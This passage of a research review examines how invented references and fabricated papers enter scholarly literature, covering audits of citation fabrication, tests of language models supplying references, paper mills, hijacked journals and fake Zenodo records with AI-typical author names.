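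*GHOSTCITE* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) ran a checker over 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security. It flagged 2,530 references. Sixteen people spent about a month reviewing these and judged 739 invalid, in 604 papers, so more than two thirds of the flags were false alarms. The share of papers with an invalid reference averaged 0.89% from 2020 to 2024 and rose to 1.61% in 2025.

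These hand-checked results fall between the two big audits. The *Nature* figure comes to roughly 0.05% of references if an affected paper has about 1.5 invented references out of 50, and the 2025 figure from Xu and colleagues is also about 0.05%. That is four times the *Lancet* rate and a fifth of the rate that Zhao and colleagues give for PubMed Central. It is probably too low, because people checked only what software had already flagged. A fair reading is that between one in 2,000 and one in 370 references in journals and conferences of this kind was invented in 2025.

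Small audits point to a rise in invented references. *Testing Our Foundations* checked 464 suspicious references by hand and confirmed that 30 were invented, all of them in recent papers. At the field's main conference, the count rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. Badalova and Mayr note that final checks for ACL 2026, a computational linguistics conference, found citations to nonexistent work in more than 100 accepted papers.

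Editors see far more invented references than readers do. Alison Johnston told *Nature* that she had rejected a quarter of some 100 submissions to her political economy journal in January 2026 because of fake references. Peer reviewers may not catch many of them. In a survey by Xu and colleagues, 77% of reviewers said they do not check references thoroughly, and 41.5% of authors admitted to pasting in ready-made reference entries without checking them.

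### What models produce when asked

Topaz also led a test of models from eight developers, *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, which came out in September 2026. The researchers took 69 passages from biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it in full without searching the web. They looked for each answer's title in the four databases used in the *Lancet* audit and reviewed every near match by hand.

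Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that does not seem to exist, and 14.9% were correct in every detail. This first rate ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for the small model Ministral 3B. Within each company's range, the smallest model produced the fewest references the researchers could verify. The test may be harder than ordinary use. In 50 of the 69 passages, the team had already identified the missing reference as fabricated, so there may have been no real paper that fitted.

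Other tests give similarly wide ranges. Xu and colleagues collected 375,440 references from 13 models across 40 areas of computer science. The share that was invented ranged from 14% to 95%, depending on the model. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) tested ten models in four fields and found rates from 11.4% to 56.8%.

Naser's rates depend heavily on what counts as a match. Under a looser rule, the rate for Claude Haiku 4.5 falls from 56.8% to 22.8%, and for GPT-4o-mini from 45.3% to 16.7%. The looser rule is probably more accurate, since 71 of 75 disputed references turned out to be real when Naser had another model search for them. Many of the "hallucinated" references were therefore real works cited with bibliographic errors.

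Naser's control prompt told the models not to cite anything, and none of the 3,030 responses contained a citation. This shows little about what the models would do without that instruction, so it is weak evidence for Naser's conclusion that models invent references only when someone asks for them.

If authors pasted in references from models like these without checking them, printed papers would contain many more invented references than they do. In the 26-model test, the five models released in 2026 invented 35.3% of their answers. At that rate, fewer than one printed reference in a hundred would need to come unchecked from a model's memory to produce the 0.27% of invented references that Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central.

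### Unfamiliar subjects

Several experiments measure how much more often models invent references when the literature on a subject is thin. Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, asked GPT-4o for literature reviews on three mental disorders. It invented 6% of its references on depression, 28% on binge eating disorder and 29% on body dysmorphic disorder, which researchers have studied much less. For binge eating disorder, the rate was 17% in a general review and 46% in a narrower one on digital treatments. For body dysmorphic disorder, the narrower review had the lower rate, but the counts are small, as the whole study covers 176 references.

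Fabrication rates also vary by field. In Naser's test, the rate was 26.6% for AI research, much of which is free online, and 50.1% for structural engineering research, which is published largely in subscription journals. In neurocritical care, a small medical specialty, researchers found that 27% of a GPT model's references and 50% of Grok's were fabricated (*Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*).

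The test most relevant to regional literatures is *Geographic Variation in LLM DOI Fabrication* (2025). The researchers asked four models for articles, with DOIs, on how people in each of ten countries seek and use information, and checked the DOIs against Crossref. About half of the DOIs for the United Kingdom and South Korea did not resolve, compared with more than 80% for India and Bangladesh.

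The researchers checked only the DOIs, so these rates don't measure how often the models invented articles. A real article with a wrong DOI counts as a failure, and the models were told to give a DOI even though many journals in poorer countries issue none. A check like this would also pass some invented references. In the study by Linardon and colleagues, GPT-4o attached DOIs to 33 invented references, and 21 of those DOIs led to real but unrelated articles. The comparison between countries is still informative because the models received the same instructions for each, but it covers only four models, three of them small, and one research field.

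### Search tools and newer models

Newer models tend to invent fewer references from memory, but not always. For *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT* (2023), Walters and Wilder had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short papers on 42 topics. According to Linardon and colleagues, 55% of GPT-3.5's references were invented, compared with 18% of GPT-4's. Naser found that the rate fell from 45.3% for OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% for GPT-5-mini, but rose from 48.8% to 56.8% between versions of Anthropic's small model. The Anthropic model also got slightly worse under the looser matching rule.

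In the 26-model test, the 2026 models invented 35.3% of their references, compared with 55.4% for all models together. Some of the improvement comes from declining to answer. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 52.1% of requests on the grounds that it could not supply reliable details, and 21.3% of the references it did give were invented. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost always answered and invented 13.0% of its references. A refusal is better for an author than a plausible fake, but because of refusals, the model with the lowest rate in the test is not the one with the best memory for references.

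Models with web search still seem to invent some of the links they cite. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web links that ten search-equipped systems cited. Between 3% and 13% neither worked nor had a copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, so they had probably never existed. The rate was 10.7% for agents that run many searches and write long reports, against 4.8% for models that search once. Some of these links may have been real, because the archive misses many pages, and small university sites may fare worst. When Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool for testing links and let them correct themselves, links confirmed as broken fell below 1%. The researchers could not classify another 10% to 20%, often because sites blocked the check. Even when a link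 works, the author, title and year beside it may be wrong.

None of this improvement had appeared in published papers by early 2026. Topaz and colleagues counted 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in the first weeks of 2026. They estimate that a paper takes 100 to 200 days from submission to publication, so authors wrote most of those papers in 2025, using that year's models.

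## What is known about smaller academic systems

Searches in English and Indonesian found no study that measures how common invented references or fabricated papers are across a country's whole literature, though audits in Portuguese, Spanish, Russian, Persian or Hindi may exist. The published evidence consists of advertisements for authorship, lists of fraudulent journals, national shares of articles in journals that Scopus later dropped, and individual cases that a reader or editor noticed. Much of it predates ChatGPT. Most of it concerns articles that authors in smaller systems published in internationally indexed journals, so it is only indirect evidence about national journals.

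### Authorship for sale

The best-documented paper mill is International Publisher, a Russian company that used a public website to sell places in the author lists of papers. Anna Abalkina, who studies academic fraud at the Freie Universität Berlin, collected 1,063 of its offers from 2019 to mid-2022 and looked for the finished articles by comparing titles, abstracts, numbers of authors, years, and the countries of journals and authors. *Publication and collaboration anomalies in academic papers originating from a paper mill* (Abalkina, 2023) reports at least 451 papers that appeared to match an offer, with authors from at least 39 countries. The places offered from 2019 to 2021 were worth about $6.5 million.

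In a post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing, Abalkina traces one sale by a paper mill. In March 2019 the mill advertised three author slots on an article about cardiovascular risk among rural people, which it planned to submit to a Venezuelan journal indexed in Scopus. That year a Venezuelan journal on hypertension published a study of cardiovascular risk in rural Irkutsk, with three Russian authors. Another advertised article, on globalization in Kazakhstan and China, matched one by five Russian researchers in an Iranian business journal. In both cases a mill serving one smaller academic system supplied a journal in another.

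The count of 451 is probably too low, because mills often rewrite an article after advertising it or place it in a different journal. But a match suggests only that somebody bought a place in the author list, and the data may still be real. A commission of the Russian Academy of Sciences found that 259 papers in predatory journals were English translations of Russian texts. In 174, the authors had copied the text word for word without credit, and in the other 85 the author list only partly overlapped with the original. These papers have false authors but report work that somebody did.

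A second network, Tanu.pro, is named after an email domain. The paper mill creates new email addresses for the papers it submits, so an author's address often points to a different country from the author's university. In *Patterns of Paper Mill Papers and Retraction Challenges*, Abalkina and Kleiner identified more than 60 suspicious domains and searched for them in Scopus in December 2024. They found 1,517 papers in 380 journals, by more than 4,500 authors at over 460 universities in 46 countries. Their abstract does not rank the countries, but a 2025 *Nature* headline, listed in *Papers and resources about Tanu.pro*, links the papers to a "Ukrainian network".

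An odd email address is weaker evidence than a matching advertisement. Some of the Tanu.pro papers also had invented data, fake suggested reviewers or plagiarized translations, but others had no fault beyond the address. Abalkina and Kleiner examined 77 of the papers in Springer journals and concluded that 20 could not be retracted under the rules of the Committee on Publication Ethics, which many publishers follow. According to HighWire Press' *Integrity at Scale*, Springer alone received 8,432 submissions tied to the network, more than five times the number of published papers that the Scopus search found across all publishers. Some of those submissions may be the same manuscript sent to several journals.

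Many of the mill's customers were senior academics. Professors, department heads and others in top university posts made up 44% of authors on the 77 papers, compared with 30% in a control group from the same journals and years. Papers with invented references, by contrast, tend to come from authors with short publication records, so buying authorship and pasting in a chatbot's references may be largely separate problems. The two groups could still overlap, because a professor in a smaller system can hold a senior post and have few indexed articles.

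*BuyTheBy* (Richardson, Hong and Abalkina, 2026) covers 18,710 advertisements from seven paper mills that operate or are registered in India, Iraq, Uzbekistan, Latvia, Russia, Ukraine and Kazakhstan. The median price of first authorship was $788, and fifth authorship cost $420. Prices ranged from $36 to more than $5,600 and varied by country, probably because mills charge what their customers can afford. The Russian company noticed that the researchers were monitoring it and added 17,763 fake offers to its site, using the titles of published articles. The researchers could filter these out because they had a price of zero and no working purchase button.

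The advertisements also indicate where mill papers are likely to appear. Scopus appears in 12,012 of the advertisements and Web of Science in 5,136, but only 124 name one of the national lists that count towards promotion in Ukraine, Kazakhstan or India. If these mills are typical, most mill papers go to indexed journals, and a filter that relies on Scopus would let them through. But the mills may not be typical, because Richardson and colleagues chose ones whose advertisements were easy to collect, and the Russian company accounts for more than two thirds of the total.

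Cheaper services get less attention. Qoraboyev's *The Crisis of Predatory Publishing in the Post-Soviet Space* (2023) describes online journals with fake indicators that publish an article for a few dozen dollars. Those articles can still count towards an academic post or title, and a search of Scopus would miss them.

### The rules that create customers

In 2011 and 2012, Russia introduced national criteria for evaluating research that included publications and citations in Scopus and Web of Science. Universities responded with new promotion rules and cash bonuses. Abalkina explains that buying authorship can then pay for itself, because authors split the price of an article ($1,300 to $6,200 at International Publisher) and each may receive a university bonus. The university reports more publications and can receive more state funding. Since all of them gain, they have little reason to ask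 who did the research.

Uzbekistan, Ukraine and Kazakhstan also require publications for advanced degrees. Under the rules in force in 2021, a candidate for Uzbekistan's higher doctorate needed at least ten articles in officially listed journals, one of them international. Qoraboyev, a scholar in Kazakhstan, describes two research cultures that have developed side by side. A small group, mostly trained in the West, works with foreign partners and publishes in good journals. A larger group at local universities faces the same pressure to publish without the training, money or contacts.

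Savina and Sterligov's *Prevalence of Potentially Predatory Publishing in Scopus on the Country Level* (2020) also links doubtful publishing to evaluation policy, mainly by examining Russia and Kazakhstan. The timing in Russia is consistent with this link. Andrei Rostovtsev, founder of Dissernet, a volunteer network that exposes academic plagiarism, says predatory publishing became widespread and systematic there after 2012.

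However, academic fraud in Russia is older than these rules. Abalkina writes that it spread through doctoral theses and research papers in the 1990s and 2000s, and Dissernet has found about 10,000 plagiarized dissertations. The new rules may therefore have moved much of an existing trade from theses and national journals into Scopus, where outsiders could count it. If so, the increase in Scopus overstates how much fraud the rules created. Counting publications also doesn't always encourage fraud. Britain's national research assessment has used Scopus data to inform expert panels, which gives an author less reason to buy a place on one more article.

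Qoraboyev predicted in 2023 that ChatGPT would make matters worse by removing one sign of a predatory text, broken English. ChatGPT also helps honest authors who write in a second language, so readers can no longer learn much from the quality of the English.

### How much national output appears in dropped journals

Scopus stops indexing journals that fail its standards, sometimes years after it accepted them. In *Percentage of articles and reviews by countries in sources discontinued by Scopus*, Kenessov (2020) calculates the share of each country's Scopus articles in a given year that appeared in these journals. By Kenessov's count for 2020, Uzbekistan's share was about 60%, or 1,740 of 2,916 articles.

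Savina and Sterligov combined journals that Scopus had dropped for "publication concerns" with those on Jeffrey Beall's lists of suspected predatory journals and publishers. Abalkina's count was narrower, covering only content from hijacked journals, in the first months of 2021.

| Country | Period | Share of the country's Scopus papers | Journals counted | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 2016 | Almost half | Beall's lists and dropped journals | Savina and Sterligov |
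| Indonesia | 2015 | 23% | An earlier version of the same list | Savina and Sterligov |
| Uzbekistan | January to May 2021 | 41.5% | Hijacked journals | Abalkina |
| Iraq | January to May 2021 | 8.4% | Hijacked journals | Abalkina |
| India | January to May 2021 | 1.5% | Hijacked journals | Abalkina |

These figures are the closest thing to national rates of doubtful publishing, but they don't measure fabrication, since they include honest studies in poor journals and miss fabricated ones in good journals. Because Beall's lists are disputed, Savina and Sterligov call the journals only "potentially" predatory, and they removed the publisher Frontiers from one version of their work.

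The shares also vary widely from year to year. An earlier version of Savina and Sterligov's list gave Kazakhstan 47–49% for 2013 and 2014 and about 30% for 2015. In a country with a few thousand Scopus papers a year, one large journal entering or leaving the index can change the share by many percentage points. The denominator leaves out most of what these countries publish at home, so the share does not show whether their national journals are sound or corrupt.

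### Journals that lose their names

Journal hijackers copy a real journal's title and registration number, and charge authors to publish. Journals without websites are the best targets. Abalkina's *How hijacked journals keep fooling one of the world's leading databases* (2021) describes the clone of *Annals of the Romanian Society for Cell Biology*, a print journal that Scopus had covered since 2009. Someone anonymously registered the clone's web address in October 2020. Scopus had indexed fewer than 100 articles a year from the real journal over the previous five years, but by mid-May 2021 it had indexed nearly 3,200 from the clone that year. One of them was about the Soviet war effort after the German invasion of 1941, a subject unrelated to cell biology. Abalkina could find no evidence that the editor-in-chief existed.

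Most authors were from India, Uzbekistan and Iraq. Some may have believed they were publishing in the real journal. The clone charged about $200 an article and published more than 5,000 articles, which comes to about $1 million.

Abalkina (2024), in *Challenges posed by hijacked journals in Scopus*, identified at least 67 hijacked journals that had entered Scopus since 2013. Scopus indexed articles from the fake journal in 33 cases, linked to the fake site from its page for the real journal in 23, and did both in 11. Scopus then removed the homepage links for all journals, but headlines on Retraction Watch's *Scopus indexed a journal with a fake editorial board* show that hijacked journals continued to get in.

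Abalkina also keeps a public list of hijacked journals with Retraction Watch. It began with just over 100 entries in May 2022 and has passed 400, with 70 to 80 new ones a year. Hijackers favor journals in the big indexes, as well as local-language and niche titles. One hijacked title was the Russian literary magazine *Novy Mir*. In a study that Abalkina cites, 66% of sampled papers from hijacked journals contained plagiarism.

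Hijacked journals are especially hard to filter out of scholarly text because the real journal and the fake one share a name and an ISSN. Excluding the title would discard the Romanian society's genuine articles along with the clone's. The two differ in web address and date. Abalkina's list helps separate them because it records addresses and keeps those that have expired.

### Cases since ChatGPT

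Haider and colleagues searched Google Scholar for papers containing either of two phrases that ChatGPT often used, "as of my last knowledge update" and "I don't have access to real-time data". They retrieved 227 papers and judged that 139 of them used a chatbot deceptively or without saying so. Eighty-nine of these were in journals not listed in Scopus, Web of Science, the Norwegian register of journals or the Directory of Open Access Journals. The rest were 19 papers in indexed journals, 19 student papers in university databases and 12 working papers.

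The search misses any paper whose author deleted the chatbot's apology, so 139 is a minimum. It also uses English phrases, so it would miss a paper in Indonesian or Russian with the same apology in its own language. The phrases are specific to particular versions of ChatGPT, so the search will find fewer papers as models change.

Haider and colleagues found 89 such papers in non-indexed journals and 19 in indexed ones, but they do not estimate how many papers from each group Google Scholar holds. The counts therefore cannot show how much more common such papers are in non-indexed journals. The two groups also differ in editing, and a copy editor at a large publisher would probably have removed the phrase and left the rest of the text as it was. Non-indexed journals are not all regional. Some serve a national community, while others exist to collect fees from anywhere.

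The most detailed account from inside a regional journal comes from *Zoodiversity*, an English-language journal published in Kyiv by the National Academy of Sciences of Ukraine. *Phantom references and the peer-review crisis* (Kharchenko, Korneyev and Filimonova, 2026) describes a review article on the ecology of a group of North African insects. Many specialists declined to review it before two eventually agreed, took a long time and recommended it. The editors provisionally accepted the manuscript and corrected its English, while the authors repeatedly emailed to ask when it would appear. During the final reference check, the production editor noticed that many recent sources had no working DOI. The editors then searched the journals' archives and found that a substantial part of the cited work did not exist.

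The invented citations were plausible enough to get past a specialist who trusted the reference list. One cited volume 12 of *Entomological Research* for 2020, when the journal had reached volume 50. Another placed a review of grasshopper ecology on pages of an agronomy journal that contain an article on weeds in legume crops. A third listed a well-known Moroccan professor, an expert on weeds, as co-author of a paper on Moroccan insects. The editors rejected the manuscript.

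They now recommend that reviewers and editors look up three to five references from different parts of each list, especially those without a DOI. This check would usually catch a list like the one they received. If half the references are invented, a random check of five has a 97% chance of finding at least one of them. The chance falls to 41% if one in ten is invented, and to 10% if a list of 50 contains only one. Most affected papers in the international audits have only one or two invented references, so the recommended check would miss most of those papers.

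The editors also want to return manuscripts before review if their recent sources lack DOIs. That rule could do more harm, because a paper on the insects of Ukraine or Morocco may depend on local journals that have never issued DOIs.

At the end of the editorial, Kharchenko and colleagues disclose that they wrote it in dialogue with Google's Gemini Pro, and say this should frighten scientists more than the invented references. The editorial contains an error of the kind they warn about. It cites a real paper by Topaz and colleagues for the claim that very many of the references that language models generate in biomedicine are entirely fabricated. That paper, an audit in the *Lancet*, counted references in published papers, nearly all of them genuine, and did not test what models produce. Kharchenko and colleagues don't say who drafted the passage, so the mistake may be theirs or Gemini's.

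Kharchenko and colleagues argue that readers have no reason to trust the data of authors who falsify sources. A group of Ethiopian authors disputes this. Their article in the *Journal of Academic Ethics*, a Springer Nature title, described what happened to people with disabilities who reported wrongdoing in Ethiopian public education. Erja Moore, an independent researcher in Finland, tried to read some of the works it cited and could not find them. Retraction Watch reports that Moore then checked all 29 references and concluded that at least 19 were fabricated. Eleven of these were supposedly in the *Journal of Business Ethics*, another Springer Nature title, so the publisher could have checked them against its own records.

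Yelkal Mulualem Walle of the University of Gondar, the corresponding author, said that he and his coauthors had generated the references with ChatGPT but that "the research is real and used real data". That may be true. In the wildlife disease case that Fiorillo describes, the researchers could supply the genuine sources when asked. In the Ethiopian case, readers have only Walle's word, and they would need to see the interviews or records behind the article to check it. Kharchenko and colleagues' inference is probably too strong as a general rule, but a reference list that is two thirds invented is a good reason to ask for the data.

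Indonesian editors are discussing the problem too. Kurniawan (2026), deputy editor of the medical journal *Medicosphere*, warns in a letter to the journal, *Indexed, Ranked, but Not Verified*, that being indexed in Scopus does not guarantee integrity. Kurniawan does not audit any journals, so the letter is evidence of concern, not of prevalence. In September 2026 the journal corrected the letter's references, which had listed the author Teixeira da Silva as "Silva JAT da", and added a declaration about generative AI. The misplaced surname was an ordinary error, but a strict automated checker might have flagged it.

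Cases like these show how invented references get into print, but not how often. The Ethiopian authors wrote for an international publisher, and the *Zoodiversity* manuscript was submitted to a regional journal but never published. We can learn little from either case about what the faculty journals of Ethiopia or Ukraine have published.

### Whether smaller systems are worse

Invented references may be more common in smaller systems because editors there are often unpaid and may lack checking software, and because models do worse on subjects with little published research. AI also offers more to researchers who have little other help. *The Verification Gap*, a survey of medical trainees and professionals in Pakistan, notes that AI can speed up writing and editing for researchers with few resources.

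Comparing journals by impact partly tests whether regional journals have more invented references, since regional journals tend to be cited less. Zhao and colleagues sorted the journals in their PubMed Central sample into ten groups by impact. The lowest group had markedly more invented references and the highest had markedly fewer. Rates in the middle groups varied between 0.11% and 0.24% with no steady trend. If weak journals were the main problem, the rate should have fallen steadily as impact rose.

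The higher rate in low-impact journals might reflect real differences in how well journals check references. It might also be partly an artifact, because Zhao and colleagues say their matching can fail for niche venues, which low-impact journals probably cite more often. Subtracting the pre-ChatGPT error rate should remove most of this effect, but not all if authors now cite more such venues. The test also covers only journals that publish biomedical articles and deposit the full text in PubMed Central. This excludes most university journals in smaller academic systems, which matter most here.

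Wealthy institutions also produce many papers with fabricated references. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe examined every paper from three leading conferences on language technology in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half were at EMNLP 2025, and more than 100 of those had passed review for its main program or for *Findings*, its companion volume. Researchers who publish at these conferences work on language models and should know their weaknesses. In *Testing Our Foundations*, the computing-education audit, the worst paper outside the field's main conference had seven invented references and appeared at a British and Irish meeting.

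Zhao and colleagues also cite a December 2025 news report about a University of Hong Kong professor who stepped down as associate dean after a scandal over AI-generated references. Moore, who found the Ethiopian case, had earlier reported invented references in Finnish master's theses.

Some middle-income countries look much worse than the United States when papers are screened for features common among fakes. *Fake publications in biomedical science* applies a simple rule, based on authors' email addresses and hospital affiliations, to samples of biomedical papers from 2020 and 2023. The rule flagged 66.7% of papers from Russia, 54.2% from India, 38.7% from China and 29.6% from Iran, against 0.4% from the United States. A flag does not show that a paper is fake, because doctors whose hospitals do not give them an email account will use a private one, which makes their honest papers more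 likely to be flagged.

Some of the samples are also tiny. The published percentages imply that the Russian figure is eight papers out of twelve. These are all from 2020 because Russia's share of world output was too small for the 2023 comparison. The study leaves out every country that produced less than 1% of the papers, which excludes most smaller academic systems.

Abalkina warns that Russia's record on academic fraud seems so bad partly because volunteers there check systematically, and that other countries may have more misconduct that nobody has counted. Counts of invented references may be skewed in a similar way, because researchers on language technology audit their own conferences, while few people audit faculty journals in Kazakhstan.

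Bought authorship and publication in hijacked or dropped journals have been far more common in certain countries, especially Uzbekistan and Kazakhstan, in the years researchers measured, but the evidence doesn't show that smaller systems are worse in general. Higher rates of invented references in the lowest-impact journals in PubMed Central suggest that smaller systems may also have more of them. But nobody has measured invented references in national journals, and the differences in international collections are smaller than the scandals suggest.

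### A sample that could settle it

A fair comparison would draw articles at random from every grade of journal in a national index, such as Indonesia's SINTA or Turkey's TR Dizin, and compare them with articles from international journals, matched by field and year. Starting from reported cases or journals under suspicion would bias the sample toward fabrication.

The sample would have to be fairly large because affected papers are rare. Suppose that 1.6% of the international papers have an invented reference, as in the *Nature* sample, and that the national rate is twice that. By the usual statistical standards, a study would need about 1,400 papers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 30 references per paper, that is 42,000 references in each group.

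Checking references to works that no international database holds would take the most work. If these made up 30% of the references in the national group, there would be 12,600 to trace through library catalogs, campus servers and printed volumes. Sixteen people took about a month to review 2,530 flagged references for Xu and colleagues, so a team of that size would need about five months. Skipping this step could make the result very wrong. İlter first reported that 17% of references in a set of survey articles about AI were fabricated, then went back to the articles' source files and put the rate at about 0.14%. The difference came from faults in how the first audit extracted and classified citations, even though databases cover that field well.

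Researchers could reduce the work by borrowing the approach of Zhao and colleagues. They would measure the share of unmatched references in the same journals in 2019 and 2025, then trace by hand only a random sample of the references behind any increase. This would cancel out the effect of local works that databases have never covered, but not the effect of indexing delays. If a thesis takes five years to reach an online catalog, articles from 2025 that cite recent theses will have more unmatched references even if nobody invented any. Comparing references to works of the same age, such as those published two years before the citing article, would partly correct for this, provided that the delays had not changed.

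The study should also include articles that authors from the same country published abroad, to separate the effect of the country from the effect of the journal. If Indonesian authors had similar rates of fabrication in national and international journals, the cause would more likely be how they write and what their universities reward. If the rate were higher only in national journals, weaker checking would be the more likely cause, and a shared reference checker connected to Indonesian catalogs might help more than changing promotion rules.

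## How invented work enters search indexes and literature reviews

A reader who looks up an invented reference may well find a record of it, because search indexes build some of their records from citations in other works. Literature reviews and AI research tools draw on the same indexes. Most of the evidence on how this happens comes from English-language papers in biomedicine, computer science and education research.

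### One invented title

Ben Williamson and Nelli Piattoeva never wrote an article called "Education Governance and Datafication". The title is believable because they published together on related subjects in 2019 and 2020. Williamson has used Google Scholar to trace the growing number of papers that cite it. It seems to be the reference with 43 citations that Tay examined.

Authors may have copied the fabricated reference from one another, but chatbots may also have invented it more than once. *How unique are hallucinated citations offered by generative Artificial Intelligence models?*, an editors' summary in Digital Humanities Now of a paper about the fabricated title, describes such references as predictable combinations of real authors, journals, dates and keywords. Two people who ask about the same subject could therefore get a citation to the same nonexistent article.

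An author who copies a made-up reference will usually reproduce its year, volume and pages, mistakes included, while a chatbot that makes up the reference again may change some of them. Andrew Heiss, of Georgia State University's school of policy studies, searched Google Scholar for bogus sources. Each time, according to Rolling Stone, he found dozens of published articles that relied on slight variations of the same made-up studies and journals. The variations suggest that chatbots made up at least some of these references again. Such repeated invention should become rarer as chatbots improve, while copying could continue without them. Heiss's searches are informal and don't show how common each is.

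In a systematic audit of computer science and security papers, Xu and colleagues found the same invalid reference in as many as 16 of them.

Once enough papers cite a title, Google Scholar may give it a citation-only entry. The entry is labelled as a citation and has no abstract and usually no link, but it appears in search results with a citation count, which a hurried author may take as a sign that the work is important. Zhao and colleagues measured how often references match no known publication but already appear in Google Scholar because other papers cite them. The rate has risen steeply since 2024 in all four of their international collections. Some of these references must be to real works that are not online, but there is no obvious reason why authors would have started citing many more of those in 2024.

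Citations have made some untraceable works visible in scholarly search systems, where a researcher could easily mistake them for real ones. Han, Manoharan and colleagues describe this as their most unexpected finding in *When Citations Lead Nowhere*. They examined more than 3,200 peer-reviewed papers on AI in education and related fields, published from 2023 to 2025, and found 69 (2.16%) with at least one reference they could not verify. Some of the 69 may only cite unusual sources or give incomplete details. The rate is close to the 1.6% in *Nature*'s sample from five large publishers.

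*HalluCitation Matters* reports that a nonexistent conference paper has a Google Scholar entry and that another paper already cites it. Reference managers, programs that store citations and format bibliographies, can import such entries automatically, so an author can cite an invented paper without using a chatbot. An invented reference is therefore weak evidence that the author who cites it used AI.

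Asking a chatbot to check may not help either. When Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT to find the reference with 43 citations, it replied confidently that the paper existed and pointed to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes identified the paper as fake because it found a social media post from the supposed authors saying so, but its answer changed with the wording of the question. An invented article credited to two little-known Indonesian agronomists would probably have no such post, and the chatbot would find only the papers that cite it.

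Invented entries also spread beyond Google Scholar. Many journal sites use software that builds a library catalog link from whatever a reference contains. Tay notes that clicking the link for an invented reference can open what looks like a catalog record, with an option to request a copy from another library. Librarians then have to look for the invented work. Çıtak (2025), in *AI corrupts academic research with citations of nonexistent studies*, writes that research librarians report spending up to 15% of their working hours on requests for records that chatbots made up. The International Committee of the Red Cross has warned that chatbots are sending people to look for nonexistent journals and archives. Scientific American's *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* gives the *Journal of International Relief* as an example.

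Invented references can distort even an index that has no citation-only entries. If the index matches references too loosely, it may attach an invented one to a real paper with a similar title and count a citation that the paper never received. Guillaume Cabanac may have learned of the garbled reference in the dental journal this way. Naddaf and Quill report that Google Scholar notified him that one of his publications had been cited, so its software had probably linked the reference to his preprint.

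### Papers by authors who do not exist

People also put fabricated papers into the indexes, sometimes to sell the citations. Richardson (2025), who helped collect the paper-mill advertisements in *BuyTheBy*, found a "Google Scholar Citation Package" for sale at $300. The advertisement linked to the profile of an apparent client whose citations rose from 135 in 2023 to 1,223 in 2024. Some of the citing papers were in journals from major publishers, but many had reached Google Scholar through PhilPapers, an online literature aggregator.

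Retraction Watch's *A citation alert led researchers to a network of fake articles* describes a 2025 conference submission that had 91 citations, nearly all from preprint servers. A researcher named Liebel opened the arXiv papers that supposedly cited it and found no mention of it. Fifteen papers on SSRN did cite it, but they were plagiarized from earlier work and their authors did not exist.

Language models tend to reuse the same names for invented people, which makes some of these papers easier to find. In *The Ghost Couple*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) gave models sets of 30 prompts asking for fictional experts. Claude Sonnet 4 named Elena Vasquez in about two thirds of its answers. When asked for a pair of experts, it named both Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen in 23% of its answers. Gemini 2.5 Flash favored Aris Thorne and Lena Petrova. Later Claude models used the couple much less often.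 Real people also have these names, so Brzozowski and Chung looked for cases where they could find nobody of that name working in the stated field at the stated institution.

They found 436 publication records with such names on ResearchGate, a social network for academics. One profile at a Nigerian university lists 35 papers on subjects as different as oil refining, medical imaging and farm advice, none of which anybody has cited. One of these papers lists both Elena Vasquez and Aris Thorne as co-authors, names typical of two different companies' models. Pages that combine surnames from the list became much more common from December 2025 and peaked at 62 a month in April 2026, while pages with comparable ordinary surnames stayed between 2 and 11 a month.

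*The AI 'Ghosts' Contaminating Academic Publishing* (Maiberg, 2026) describes Research Gold, a company that offered AI-generated medical research as human work. The company listed Elena Vasquez as its founder and lead methodologist.

The largest group of papers was on Zenodo, a free repository run by the physics laboratory CERN. Brzozowski and Chung searched it for two journal titles from their earlier results, the *Journal of Functional Materials* and the *Journal of Computer Engineering*, and got 1,661 records. Six were genuine papers from a journal with a similar name. The other 1,655 had real DOIs from Zenodo but listed journals that Brzozowski and Chung say do not exist. The records gave publication dates between 2020 and 2023, although 99% of the DOIs dated from March and April 2026. Uploads averaged about 27 a day in those two months, up from one or two a month through 2025. Elena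 Vasquez was the most frequent author, with 77 papers, although the search did not use her name.

Brzozowski and Chung rely on three signs of fabrication: Crossref has no entry for either journal, the DOIs are years newer than the stated dates, and no record links to a publisher's DOI. But a genuine regional journal could show all three. If a university journal scans its issues from 2005 and uploads them to Zenodo to get free DOIs, Crossref may have no entry for it, the DOIs will be new, and there will be no publisher's DOI to link to. A general filter based on these signs would exclude legitimate back issues.

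Other evidence keeps the case against the 1,655 records strong. Websites under both titles publish PDFs and claim real registration numbers, one of which belongs to *Gongneng Cailiao*, a Chinese journal that Scopus has covered since 1993. This copying resembles a hijacking, but it also complicates the claim that the venue is invented, since *Journal of Functional Materials* is a natural English version of the Chinese title. The burst of uploads and the frequent appearance of the name Elena Vasquez are better evidence. However, her name is on fewer than 5% of the records, and Brzozowski and Chung's tests did not find that the models habitually produce any of the other most frequent author names.

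It is less clear how far these papers have spread. Brzozowski and Chung write in their introduction that Google Scholar and Semantic Scholar index the invented names without verification. They found two papers in Semantic Scholar credited to Elara Voss, a name that OpenAI's models often produce. One had a valid DOI from a conference in North Macedonia, and the other was in a predatory journal. ResearchGate pages can also reach Google Scholar. But none of the 1,655 Zenodo records were in Semantic Scholar by May 2026, and Brzozowski and Chung found no sign that genuine papers had cited them.

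### What a DOI certifies

Anyone with a free account can create a DOI on Zenodo. The uploader enters the title, authors, journal and publication date. DataCite, the agency that registers Zenodo's DOIs, adds the time of registration, which the uploader cannot change. The DOI therefore shows when somebody registered the record, but not that the authors exist or that a journal accepted the paper.

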